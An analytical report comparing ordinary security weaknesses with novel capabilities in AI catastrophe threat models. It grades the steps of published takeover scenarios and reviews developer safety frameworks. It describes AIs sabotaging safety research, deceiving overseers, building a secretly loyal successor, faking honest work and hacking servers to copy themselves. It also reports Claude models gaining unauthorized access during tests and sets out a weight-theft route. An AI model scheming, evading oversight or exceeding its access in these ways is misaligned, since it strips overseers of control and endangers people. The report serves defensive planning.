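# Ordinary institutional weaknesses and novel capabilities in AI catastrophe scenarios

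## What counts as an ordinary weakness and what as a novel capability

Accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe differ widely in how much new ability they require. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone, gives an example that requires a great deal. An AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble into a microscopic factory. The factory leads to artificial bacteria that run on sunlight, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. Nobody has built such a factory. A break-in reported by SiliconANGLE (2026) relied instead on an ordinary weakness. In April 2026, a few members of a private online forum used the credentials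 of a member who worked for a contractor to get into Mythos, an AI model that its maker, Anthropic, had opened only to selected testers.

Anyone who plans defences against dangerous AI has to divide money and attention between these two kinds of danger. The contractor's login is an ordinary weakness: a gap that standard good practice would find or close, like a shared password, an unchecked supplier or an alert that nobody reads. The protein factory is a novel capability, an ability that lets an attacker take a route defenders have not met before. Planners who give novel capabilities too much weight neglect gaps they already know how to close, while those who give them too little prepare only for familiar attacks. The border between the two is less clear than in these examples, and much of the disagreement is about where to draw it.

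### Threat models and catastrophes

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause harm, how they might do it, what they might target, and what stands in their way. The term comes from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence for something such as an application, a piece of data or a whole environment. Writers on AI often leave out the defence. The passage about the protein factory has an attacker, a route and a target, but nobody tries to stop the attack, so it is a scenario and not yet a threat model.

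There is no agreed threshold at which harm from AI becomes a catastrophe. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, sets it at a single incident that kills or badly injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a higher threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk.

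The survey's threshold for deaths is about 20,000 times the Californian one. A criminal who attacked a hospital network with stolen passwords might conceivably reach the lower threshold. It is much harder to imagine the same criminal killing several million people, and harder still to imagine them causing human extinction. So people who think catastrophes need only ordinary weaknesses and people who think they need novel capabilities may simply have different catastrophes in mind.

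A threat model of advanced AI covers three routes to catastrophe. People may misuse a system, for instance to make a weapon. Somebody may steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and then run it without the developer's restrictions. Or an AI system may act against the people who operate it. The Californian law covers much of the same ground. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly lists expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of control. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, adds systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. These may turn out to be serious, but a threat model does not suit them because they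 involve no attacker or break-in.

Mild incidents resembling the third route have been documented, although it sounds the most like fiction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly sealed simulation to the open internet.

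### Three grades of step

This report grades each step of a scenario or incident separately, because a single story can contain an email, a bribe and an impossible machine. The scale below has three grades. It is a working tool for this inquiry, not an established standard.

An *ordinary step* is one that needs only an ordinary weakness. For example, early in 2026 an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that filter the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker looked for management pages reachable from the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on them. Logging in required no second proof of identity.

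An *expert step* needs a new flaw or technique of a kind that skilled human teams have also found. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that Anthropic used Mythos to find a security flaw that had gone unreported for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Human researchers also find old flaws in respected software, so this counts as an expert step.

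A *beyond-human step* needs an ability that no human team has shown, such as designing proteins that assemble themselves into a working factory in a beaker.

Exploiting a software flaw can be an ordinary step or an expert one, depending on whether a patch was available. When a software maker publishes a patch, the flaw becomes public knowledge. An organisation that still has not installed the patch months later has left open a gap that routine maintenance would have closed, so exploiting it is an ordinary step. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists and good maintenance does not directly protect against it. Finding and exploiting one is an expert step, even though the code that does the damage may look much the same as in an attack on a known flaw.

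The firewall campaign shows the difference from the attacker's side. In notes that AWS found on an unprotected server, the attacker mentions several publicly catalogued flaws, one with a catalogue number from 2019. Most attempts to exploit them failed because the targets had installed the patches, had closed the necessary ports, or were running a version without the flaw. Where the attacker did get in, some of the later steps relied on well-known, freely available tools even though they sound formidable, including the extraction of every password record in an organisation's central directory. A step is better graded by whether a competent defender following standard advice would have stopped it than by how technical it sounds.

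Grades also change with time. A zero-day becomes a known flaw the day its patch appears, and within months it is an ordinary weakness wherever administrators have not installed the patch. The boundary of the top grade moves too. Yudkowsky recalls critics who asked how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of folded proteins without planet-sized computers, and he says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts those shapes. A step is graded "beyond-human" because people have not done it so far, which does not make it impossible. Whether an AI system has shown the ability is a separate question for each step in that grade.

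Speed and scale are better treated as a separate dimension from this ladder. AWS judged the firewall attacker, a person or small group, to have low-to-medium skill. Using at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks, the attacker reached roughly fifteen devices a day between 11 January and 18 February, across more than 55 countries. Each entry was an ordinary step. The number of entries was new, and AWS reckoned that such a reach would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

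Distinguishing scale from novel capability is useful because the two call for different defences, even though one could argue that an AI which tries ten thousand systems at once without tiring has gone beyond human ability. A strong password with a second proof of identity works about as well against the ten-thousandth attempt as against the first, and in this campaign the attacker moved on when targets proved hard. But a safeguard that depends on a person reading an alert by the next morning becomes less effective as the attacker gets faster. Many ordinary break-ins can also add up to a catastrophe that no single one would cause, and a threat model that records only the grade of each step will miss this.

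### Three meanings of "overweight"

The complaint that threat models overweight novel capabilities can mean that scenarios give these capabilities too much space, that their probability is overestimated, or that too much money and effort goes into guarding against them. People conflate these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The amount of text given to each element of a scenario is the easiest thing to check and probably the least important. Yudkowsky writes far more about the nanotechnology than about the order for DNA, but he offers the nanotechnology as a "lower-bound model", a concrete example of his more general claim that a sufficiently capable system with some channel to the outside world will not find it hard to acquire overpowering abilities. Showing that the protein factory would never work would not refute the general claim. A strange technology also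 takes more words to explain than a stolen password. A scenario that describes one element at much greater length can still mislead readers about what is likely, even if its author does not make the same mistake.

Overweighting novel capabilities in probability means assigning too high a chance that a catastrophe, if one comes, will depend on one. The available estimates are of limited use in judging this because they do not separate catastrophes that depend on a novel capability from those that do not. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk, assuming business as usual. But these areas are kinds of harm, such as "weapons & cyberattacks", and a cyberattack can consist entirely of ordinary steps or depend on something nobody has seen.

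The likelihood of a danger and the number of people it could kill don't by themselves determine how much money and effort it should get. Suppose, for illustration, that stolen logins carry a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and a newly invented technology carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 10,000 expected deaths from the logins and eight million from the technology. The less probable danger could therefore deserve most of the budget. It could also deserve hardly any, if no measure available today would reduce it while a modest sum would halve the danger from logins. To show that spending is lopsided, a critic has to say what an additional dollar would achieve against each danger. Neither a count of past break-ins nor a vivid scenario is enough to establish that.

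### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

A broader form of the complaint predates today's AI systems. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) examined the study of existential risk from the standpoint of law and policy. They found that researchers mostly started from a single dramatic event, such as a nuclear war or a misaligned superintelligence, and traced the path from that event to the end of humanity. Researchers paid less attention to slower, more complex ways for a civilisation to fail, although these "boring apocalypses" could also end humanity.

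Their argument borrows three words from the study of natural disasters. A *hazard* is the external source of peril. A *vulnerability* is a weakness inside human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb. *Exposure* is the surface on which the two meet. In the words of Liu and colleagues, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". An earthquake is a hazard, buildings that cannot stand the shaking are a vulnerability, and putting those buildings in an earthquake zone is exposure. Their formula is

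Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

and PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a guide to the components of disaster risk, has the same one. Nobody can put real numbers into it for the fall of a civilisation. What the multiplication sign does convey is that bringing any one factor close to zero brings the risk down with it, however large the others are.

In the firewall campaign, the attacker with AI tools was the hazard, the weak passwords were the vulnerability, and the management page open to the whole internet was the exposure. Limiting that page to a few known addresses would have kept this attacker out even with a weak password. (Security engineers also use "vulnerability" for a defect in software. Here such a defect is a "flaw", and "vulnerability" keeps the wider sense.) In these terms, a novel capability increases the hazard, while an ordinary weakness is part of the vulnerability or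 exposure.

Later work on AI has taken up the idea. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that a moderate rise in society's vulnerability could suddenly allow massive exploitation by existing AI capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI has, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The AI may reach this state through its own manoeuvres, or people may put it there by deploying it in a high-stakes setting and granting it the permissions. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure such background conditions, including a country's reliance on digital services.

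Liu and colleagues (2018) call the neglected paths "potentially more likely". The qualifier is appropriate, since they offer no count of cases and rely instead on historical studies in which small shocks brought down fragile societies. Their vulnerabilities are mostly features of whole civilisations, such as dependence on a few staple crops, and a contractor's login is a much smaller thing. Their scheme also classes AI as a hazard, a vulnerability that people maintain on purpose, and an exposure. That may be fair to the subject, but it makes the categories hard to use for sorting.

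Two of their points hold despite these doubts. They argued that superhuman AI would be enough to cause an existential disaster but is not necessary for one. They also warned that a policy that blocks one spectacular path may barely change the overall chance of disaster, yet lead governments to believe they have dealt with the problem.

They also allowed an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter and the only defence is to stop the hazard itself. Their examples include a physics experiment that makes the Earth's neighbourhood uninhabitable. Yudkowsky's AI would belong in that class once its bacteria are in everyone's blood. Before then, it still has to get onto the internet, place an order with a company and find somebody willing to mix the contents of a beaker.

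## Taking published takeover scenarios apart step by step

Most published accounts of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, mix easy and hard steps, as Yudkowsky's does. Splitting an account into its steps shows where the hard ones come and whether the takeover depends on them.

### The procedure

The first step is to divide the story into four stages. *Access* is how the AI, or a person misusing it, first gets to use something that can do harm, such as a company's servers or a laboratory. *Spread* is how it gets from there into other systems and institutions. *Acquisition of resources* covers money, computers, weapons and human helpers. It also covers greater ability, since a cleverer successor built by the AI is a more useful resource than money. The *decisive step* makes the harm impossible for people to undo. The stages may come in a different order, and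 one stage may contain several steps.

Each step then gets a grade of ordinary, expert or beyond-human. In many scenarios, a company or a government gives the AI its access, so no break-in is needed. Such a step counts as ordinary, with the note "granted". This stretches the term a little. Good practice would stop managers from ignoring a warning and leaving a suspect AI in charge of their security, but there is no established practice for deciding how much of its work a whole economy should hand over to machines.

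An analyst can then test which steps the outcome depends on by removing each one, or swapping in its easiest substitute, and checking whether the ending still follows. A step that requires beyond-human capabilities but has several easy substitutes matters less than its prominence in the story suggests. An ordinary step with no substitute is a good place for a safeguard.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* contains similar flowcharts. In the one for gradual loss of control, capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. No single agent causes the disaster, so much of its prevention depends on how society adopts AI and how people meet their needs. The flowchart shows the order of events, and grades show how hard each one would be.

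### *AI 2027* worked in full

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two endings. In the one where the race continues, an AI kills nearly everybody. The story suits a full grading because it describes many of its steps in enough detail for a reader to dispute the grade.

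AI 2027 contains one proper break-in. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of a model called Agent-2. An insider with administrator credentials, who may be friendly, coerced or unwitting, lets them into the servers. This step is ordinary, because limiting and monitoring such accounts is standard practice. The spies then get encryption keys through a side channel, inferring them from how a chip behaves while it handles them. This is an expert step, since skilled human teams have found such leaks. Finally, they copy a file of about 3 terabytes in fragments of roughly 100 gigabytes, each from a different server. To avoid a noticeable spike in traffic, each server sends less than 1 gigabyte a second out of a data centre that can send about 100. The active operation takes under two hours and requires planning and skill, but nothing beyond human ability.

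This theft intensifies the race and gives OpenBrain's managers another reason to hurry. The takeover does not strictly depend on it, though, because DeepCent is only about six months behind OpenBrain before the theft.

Agent-4, the AI that eventually takes over, gets its access in a more ordinary way. By September 2027, it runs much of OpenBrain's daily business, including its cybersecurity, so it has no reason to escape. Its overseers become suspicious. Adding random noise to copies of the model improves their performance on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work, and probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Researchers write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using the model. This step relies on an ordinary institutional weakness, because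 Agent-4 has failed to avoid suspicion and stays in use only because the committee disregards the warning.

Agent-4 then takes the scenario's first step beyond human ability by designing a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. To do this, it has to find a way to give an AI the goals its maker intends, which OpenBrain's researchers have failed to do. It also works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as readable code. No human team has done either with a system of this kind.

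Agent-5 then spreads into the government as an adviser to officials, members of Congress and military leaders. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid giving it irresistible powers of persuasion, and maintain that the story would work if it were only as good at politics as "a typical corporate lobbyist". That level of persuasion is ordinary, but it works in the story because Agent-5 is extraordinarily useful. Officials trust it partly because its advice is better than any human's, and its products soon set off an economic boom. A lobbyist of average talent with no such record would find it harder to win control of a military build-up.

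By the end of 2028, factories directed by Agent-5 produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues support this growth by noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, which makes a robot economy that doubles in about a year seem less outlandish. But Agent-5's factory designs are also generations ahead of existing ones, so this step requires beyond-human capability.

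In mid-2030, a merged successor to the American and Chinese AIs releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They infect almost everyone without causing symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them. This step is also beyond human ability and is the most memorable part of the story, but the outcome hardly depends on it because robots could already overpower any human resistance. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that people probably last had a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, two and a half years before the attack. Even then, humans could probably still have shut Agent-5 down, but they didn't try.

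The takeover depends mainly on two earlier steps, in which an AI builds a successor that is secretly loyal to it and a committee ignores a warning. The other ending of *AI 2027* supports this reading. It branches off at the committee's decision, with the same suspect AI, and humans stay in control. *AI 2027* thus makes the outcome depend on a committee vote, even though it gives the AI extraordinary abilities. Both endings are fiction, so the contrast is evidence of what informed forecasters believe, not of what would happen.

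### Six scenarios compared

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential early book on the subject, describes a takeover in four phases, summarised in a reading group's post, *Superintelligence 8*. First, researchers build an AI that gets steadily better at helping to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, which sets off an "intelligence explosion". Third, it makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing humans to remove opposition. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help the AI take over, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so any step that relies on a superpower is by definition beyond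 human ability.

Holden Karnofsky set out to do without such powers in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and relies on numbers. Using one set of estimates, he supposes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ computer operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run

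10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. In Karnofsky's story, these copies exploit security holes in their own company's servers and fake the signs of honest work. They recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property, earn money by trading, and build up weapons at a safe "headquarters" until they can overpower everyone else. In another version, people create only a few AIs, and one of them hacks into enough servers to copy itself, finds a few helpers and grows from there.

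Two accounts have no takeover plot in the usual sense. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by rejecting the picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In its first part, machine learning makes society better at pursuing whatever it can measure, which may not be what people want, and the result is a slow catastrophe. In the second part, training produces systems that tend to expand their own influence, and sudden breakdowns follow. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the systems that run society as AI improves in small increments.

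| Scenario | Access | Spread | Acquisition of resources | Decisive step | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Ordinary (granted by its developers) | Beyond-human: hacking and manipulation | Beyond-human: self-improvement | Beyond-human: open use of superior powers | One AI outgrowing everybody else |
| *What failure looks like* | Ordinary (granted) | Ordinary (granted) | Ordinary (granted) | Slow drift or sudden breakdown, no exotic weapon | Society continuing to rely on AI that pursues the wrong things |
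| *AGI Ruin* | Ordinary: internet access, a mail order | Ordinary: a bribed or persuaded helper | Beyond-human: a self-assembling factory | Beyond-human: artificial bacteria | Some overpowering ability, not necessarily this one |
| Cold Takes | Ordinary or expert: security holes | Ordinary: rented servers, human allies | Expert, on a huge scale | Expert, on a huge scale | Very many AIs acting together |
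| *AI 2027* | Ordinary (granted despite a warning) | Ordinary: advice and lobbying | Beyond-human: a loyal successor, then robot factories | Beyond-human, but replaceable | The committee's vote and the loyal successor |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Ordinary (granted) | Ordinary (granted) | Ordinary (granted) | Slow loss of influence, no single step | Nobody halting or reversing the trend |

In all six rows, the AI gains access using no more than expert human ability. The decisive step is beyond-human in only three, and in all three the AI has already shown a beyond-human ability while acquiring resources. The beyond-human steps therefore don't cluster at the end, and defenders have usually been facing a superior opponent for a while before the spectacular weapon appears.

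The attacker's advantage is smallest in gaining access, but protecting access would help less than this suggests, because in four of the six scenarios people give the AI the access it starts with. Better passwords would not have kept Agent-4 out of OpenBrain's security systems, because the company had put it in charge of them. Decisions about what an AI may do, and who can withdraw that permission, would matter more.

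Six well-known scenarios are too few to support any claim about scenarios in general. They leave out at least two that belong in a fuller comparison: Joshua Clymer's 2025 story of a takeover within two years, and the one in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same year. The grades for Bostrom, Christiano and *Gradual Disempowerment* are based on the outline of the argument rather than every passage, and Bostrom's relies on summaries of one chapter. Another grader could reach different results. For example, Karnofsky's AIs might infiltrate computers worldwide until they can disable or control most other people's equipment. A skilled team could manage any one of those intrusions, but nobody has managed all of them together. The step is graded "expert" because scale is treated separately. A grader who considers scale on this order an ability in itself would call the step "beyond-human",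 and the beyond-human count would rise from three to four.

### The "lower bound" argument

Critics often complain that the abilities these stories depend on most, such as self-improvement, are the least explained. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* disputes the idea that an AI could improve very quickly because it can absorb large amounts of data quickly. It argues that the time needed to produce each more capable version of the AI matters more, and that Bostrom doesn't establish how long this would take. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose review of Bostrom's book appears in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that much greater intelligence must bring much greater power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis answers that a far larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, so a superintelligence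 might exceed people as an elephant exceeds a mouse, without gaining that kind of power.

The complaint about missing detail is fair to Bostrom's outline but much less so to *AI 2027*, which gives figures for self-improvement that a sceptic who finds them too high can dispute one by one. In the story, OpenBrain's workforce in March 2027 is equal to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast. Its progress on algorithms speeds up only fourfold, because programming is not the only limit on research. Later, 300,000 copies of a better researcher, thinking at 50 times human speed, raise the pace about fiftyfold and run short of computing power for experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the path from automated research engineering to AI better than humans at everything could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

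Yudkowsky replies differently, saying that he meant his nanotechnology example as a lower bound, a value that the true one cannot fall below, and not as a forecast. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for his book with Soares, gives another example of a lower bound. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons in a brain fire about a hundred times. Suppose that doing the work of one firing takes as many as a thousand transistor operations. A transistor switching a billion times a second could still do the work of a million firings a second, which is 10,000 times the speed of the neuron. The calculation is meant to show that physics allows thought at least this fast, not to predict how an AI will be built or how many operations it takes to simulate a neuron.

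The argument in *AGI Ruin* has the same form. Yudkowsky believes existing analyses set a minimum for what nanotechnology could physically do, and that this minimum is already enough to kill everyone. He argues that a sufficiently powerful mind would find that method or a better one. Alternatively, he says, an AI might get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack, or it might be clever enough to treat people as "manipulable machinery". So the reply succeeds against critics who attack only the protein factory.

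The argument is weaker when applied to any particular AI. Even if physics allows at least this much, a given system may not be able to do it by a given date. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster still has to wait for a chemical reaction, unless it can predict the result well enough to skip the experiment. Yudkowsky covers this gap with the word "sufficiently", which makes his conclusion hard to deny but leaves open which systems qualify. His conclusion does not depend on nanotechnology, but the alternatives he lists also require abilities that no human team has shown, so it still depends on some beyond-human ability.

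Bostrom draws a similar inference. He thinks a superintelligence would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, and that one can conclude this without knowing how it would do so. He makes this conditional on the superintelligence having no intellectual peers and on humans having arranged no effective safety measures in advance. Those are large exceptions for a threat model. Because the argument assumes there are no effective safeguards, it cannot help anyone choose between safeguards.

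Yudkowsky would say that asking for the details misunderstands the problem. People in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have understood why cold air came out, because the design relies on laws of physics they did not know. He expects a superintelligence to exploit similar gaps in our knowledge, above all our knowledge of human minds. He may be right about a mind so far ahead of ours, but then a defender has no steps to examine or routes to block, and the only sensible advice is to prevent such a system from being built or to make sure it doesn't want to harm anyone. The routes that people do understand still deserve attention, because less capable systems could also use them.

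Other writers answer the critics by leaving out exotic steps such as nanotechnology or superhuman persuasion. Karnofsky's Cold Takes is the clearest case, and it shows that an argument for takeover can survive without them. But it asks readers to accept, for the sake of argument, that AI systems throughout the world coordinate against humanity. People may also react before the AIs have grown rich. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader predicts that the world would close its stock markets permanently rather than let a single trading AI dominate them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, since revolutions can move from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

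A scenario without an exotic step still depends on new abilities. Karnofsky's begins with hundreds of millions of copies of a machine that can do any remote job, and no such machine existed when he wrote it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including *Gradual Disempowerment*, observes that accounts of this kind share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. Step-by-step grading can miss this novelty because it lies in the background assumptions rather than in one dramatic step. Graders should therefore write down a scenario's starting assumptions too and ask of them, as they do of each step, whether the ending would still follow with today's AI systems.

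### What vivid detail does to judgement

A story with dates, names and a plot is easier to picture than a general claim, and people tend to mistake ease of picturing for likelihood. Psychologists call one form of this error the conjunction fallacy. It consists in judging a detailed description more probable than a plainer one that already covers it. The rule people break is simple. For any two events A and B,

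P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A),

and since the last factor is never more than 1, adding B can never make the whole more likely.

Take some made-up figures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI gains control of a leading AI company. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it goes on to win over the government, then a 50% chance that it builds a robot economy, and then a 20% chance that it kills people with an engineered disease. The chance of the full story is

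0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.005,

or half of one percent. A reader who has just followed the AI from the boardroom to the epidemic may well feel surer of that whole sequence than of the bare claim that an AI could gain control of a company, though the bare claim is twenty times as likely.

A sceptic can misuse this arithmetic to understate the risk. The low figure is the probability of only one scenario, and an AI that skips the disease may do as much harm with drones. It is also easy to choose factors that are too small. Each factor should be the chance of that step once all the earlier ones have happened, but people often forget to adjust for this. Four steps at 50% each give about 6%, but an AI that manages the first step has probably shown some of the skill it needs for the others. If the chances are 50%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the result is about 32%.

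Lifland said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if the story is unlikely. When *AI 2027* came out, he and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence. Their median estimates were somewhat later, so they thought the date in the title was probably too early.

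The detail is still useful in practice. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and report that having to be concrete gave them a much better sense of how such a contest might go. Their account of the Agent-2 theft is specific enough for a security engineer to suggest a tighter limit on outgoing traffic or two people's approval for administrator access, whereas the claim that a clever AI would find a way out is too vague to suggest fixes for.

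The made-up figures also help show where a safeguard would reduce risk the most. Halving the 10% chance that an AI gains control of the company would halve the risk from every ending that starts there, including endings nobody has described. A safeguard that halved the 20% chance of an engineered disease would halve the risk from that ending but leave the risk from drones unchanged.

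## What formal threat models of AI companies and researchers count

AI companies and security researchers also write threat models to guide what a company tests, protects and reports. These documents contain little of the exotic technology in the scenarios. Anthropic's current safety policy, for instance, has nothing like a protein factory. But companies that follow such documents usually strengthen their safeguards because a model has become more capable, and seldom because someone has noticed a careless supplier or a shared password.

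### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold describes, in advance, an ability that would call for stronger safeguards if a model gained it. The company tests new models for that ability and changes how it handles any model that has it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two risk levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High in some area of risk, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce that risk before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

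Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown software flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Finding one such flaw takes expertise, but the novelty is how much of this work one model can do unsupervised. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework when *Path to Astra* came out, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

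Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

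The threshold for automated research has two alternative tests. Models meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Progress is then

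3 × 3 = 9-fold a year,

and double the pace means two such years in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

The remaining threshold covers misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended. A system meets it only if it has some ability to act alone and to deceive, and people also rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would probably have met it once OpenBrain put it in charge of cybersecurity, even without becoming more capable.

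The consequences of crossing a threshold have become less definite. GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It commits to delaying its own work only in certain situations, for example when it has a clear lead over competitors. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

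Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can also be difficult. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. An earlier outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

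### How much concerns the company itself

About six of the 21 pages in Anthropic's policy deal with risk reports, outside review and governance. They include some protection against the kind of ignored warning that determines the outcome of *AI 2027*. For example, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions. The policy covers everyday security much more briefly. It addresses suppliers in a phrase about "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates", and it has no section on what to do after a break-in.

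Anthropic discusses human insiders mainly under its threshold for automated research. At that threshold, it recommends that developers show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. A dishonest employee could do serious damage before AI can automate research, so it is odd that insiders get their fullest treatment at that threshold.

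Anthropic once gave a reason for leaving some insiders out. In May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by ASL-3, the security standard it was then applying to models that could help with known kinds of weapon. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its restrictions, and that a universal jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its restrictions on almost any subject, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model. The comparison of likelihoods is sensible, but one thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unrestricted model.

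The policy is a poor guide to the safeguards Anthropic uses, because the company now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. A more detailed list, with 17 entries, dates from October 2024, when ASL-3 was still a plan, and Anthropic (2026) still had it on its policy page in May 2026. One way to grade each entry is to ask whether a competent adviser would recommend it to any organisation with valuable data. Entries that pass this test guard mainly against ordinary steps, while those that make sense chiefly against a skilled team that can get past standard defences guard against expert steps.

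| Main target | Number | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 13 | Limited staff access; restricted research tools; software inventory; checks on outside software; records of where software came from; approved programs only; patching; vetted hardware suppliers; temporary, jointly approved access to weights; reviewed infrastructure changes; cloud configuration checks; central logs; monitoring of access to critical assets |
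| Expert steps | 3 | Simulated sophisticated attacks; decoys such as fake model weights; sweeps for surveillance devices |
| Beyond-human steps | 0 | None |
| No particular step | 1 | An executive council on risk |

Some grades are debatable, since many ordinary companies do not require several people to approve access to their most valuable files, and few keep full records of where each piece of software came from. Moving both controls to the expert group would still leave 11 ordinary ones. The list describes plans, some already in place at the time, but not how well they worked. The count also leaves out cost, and one good defence against spies may cost more than several ordinary controls together.

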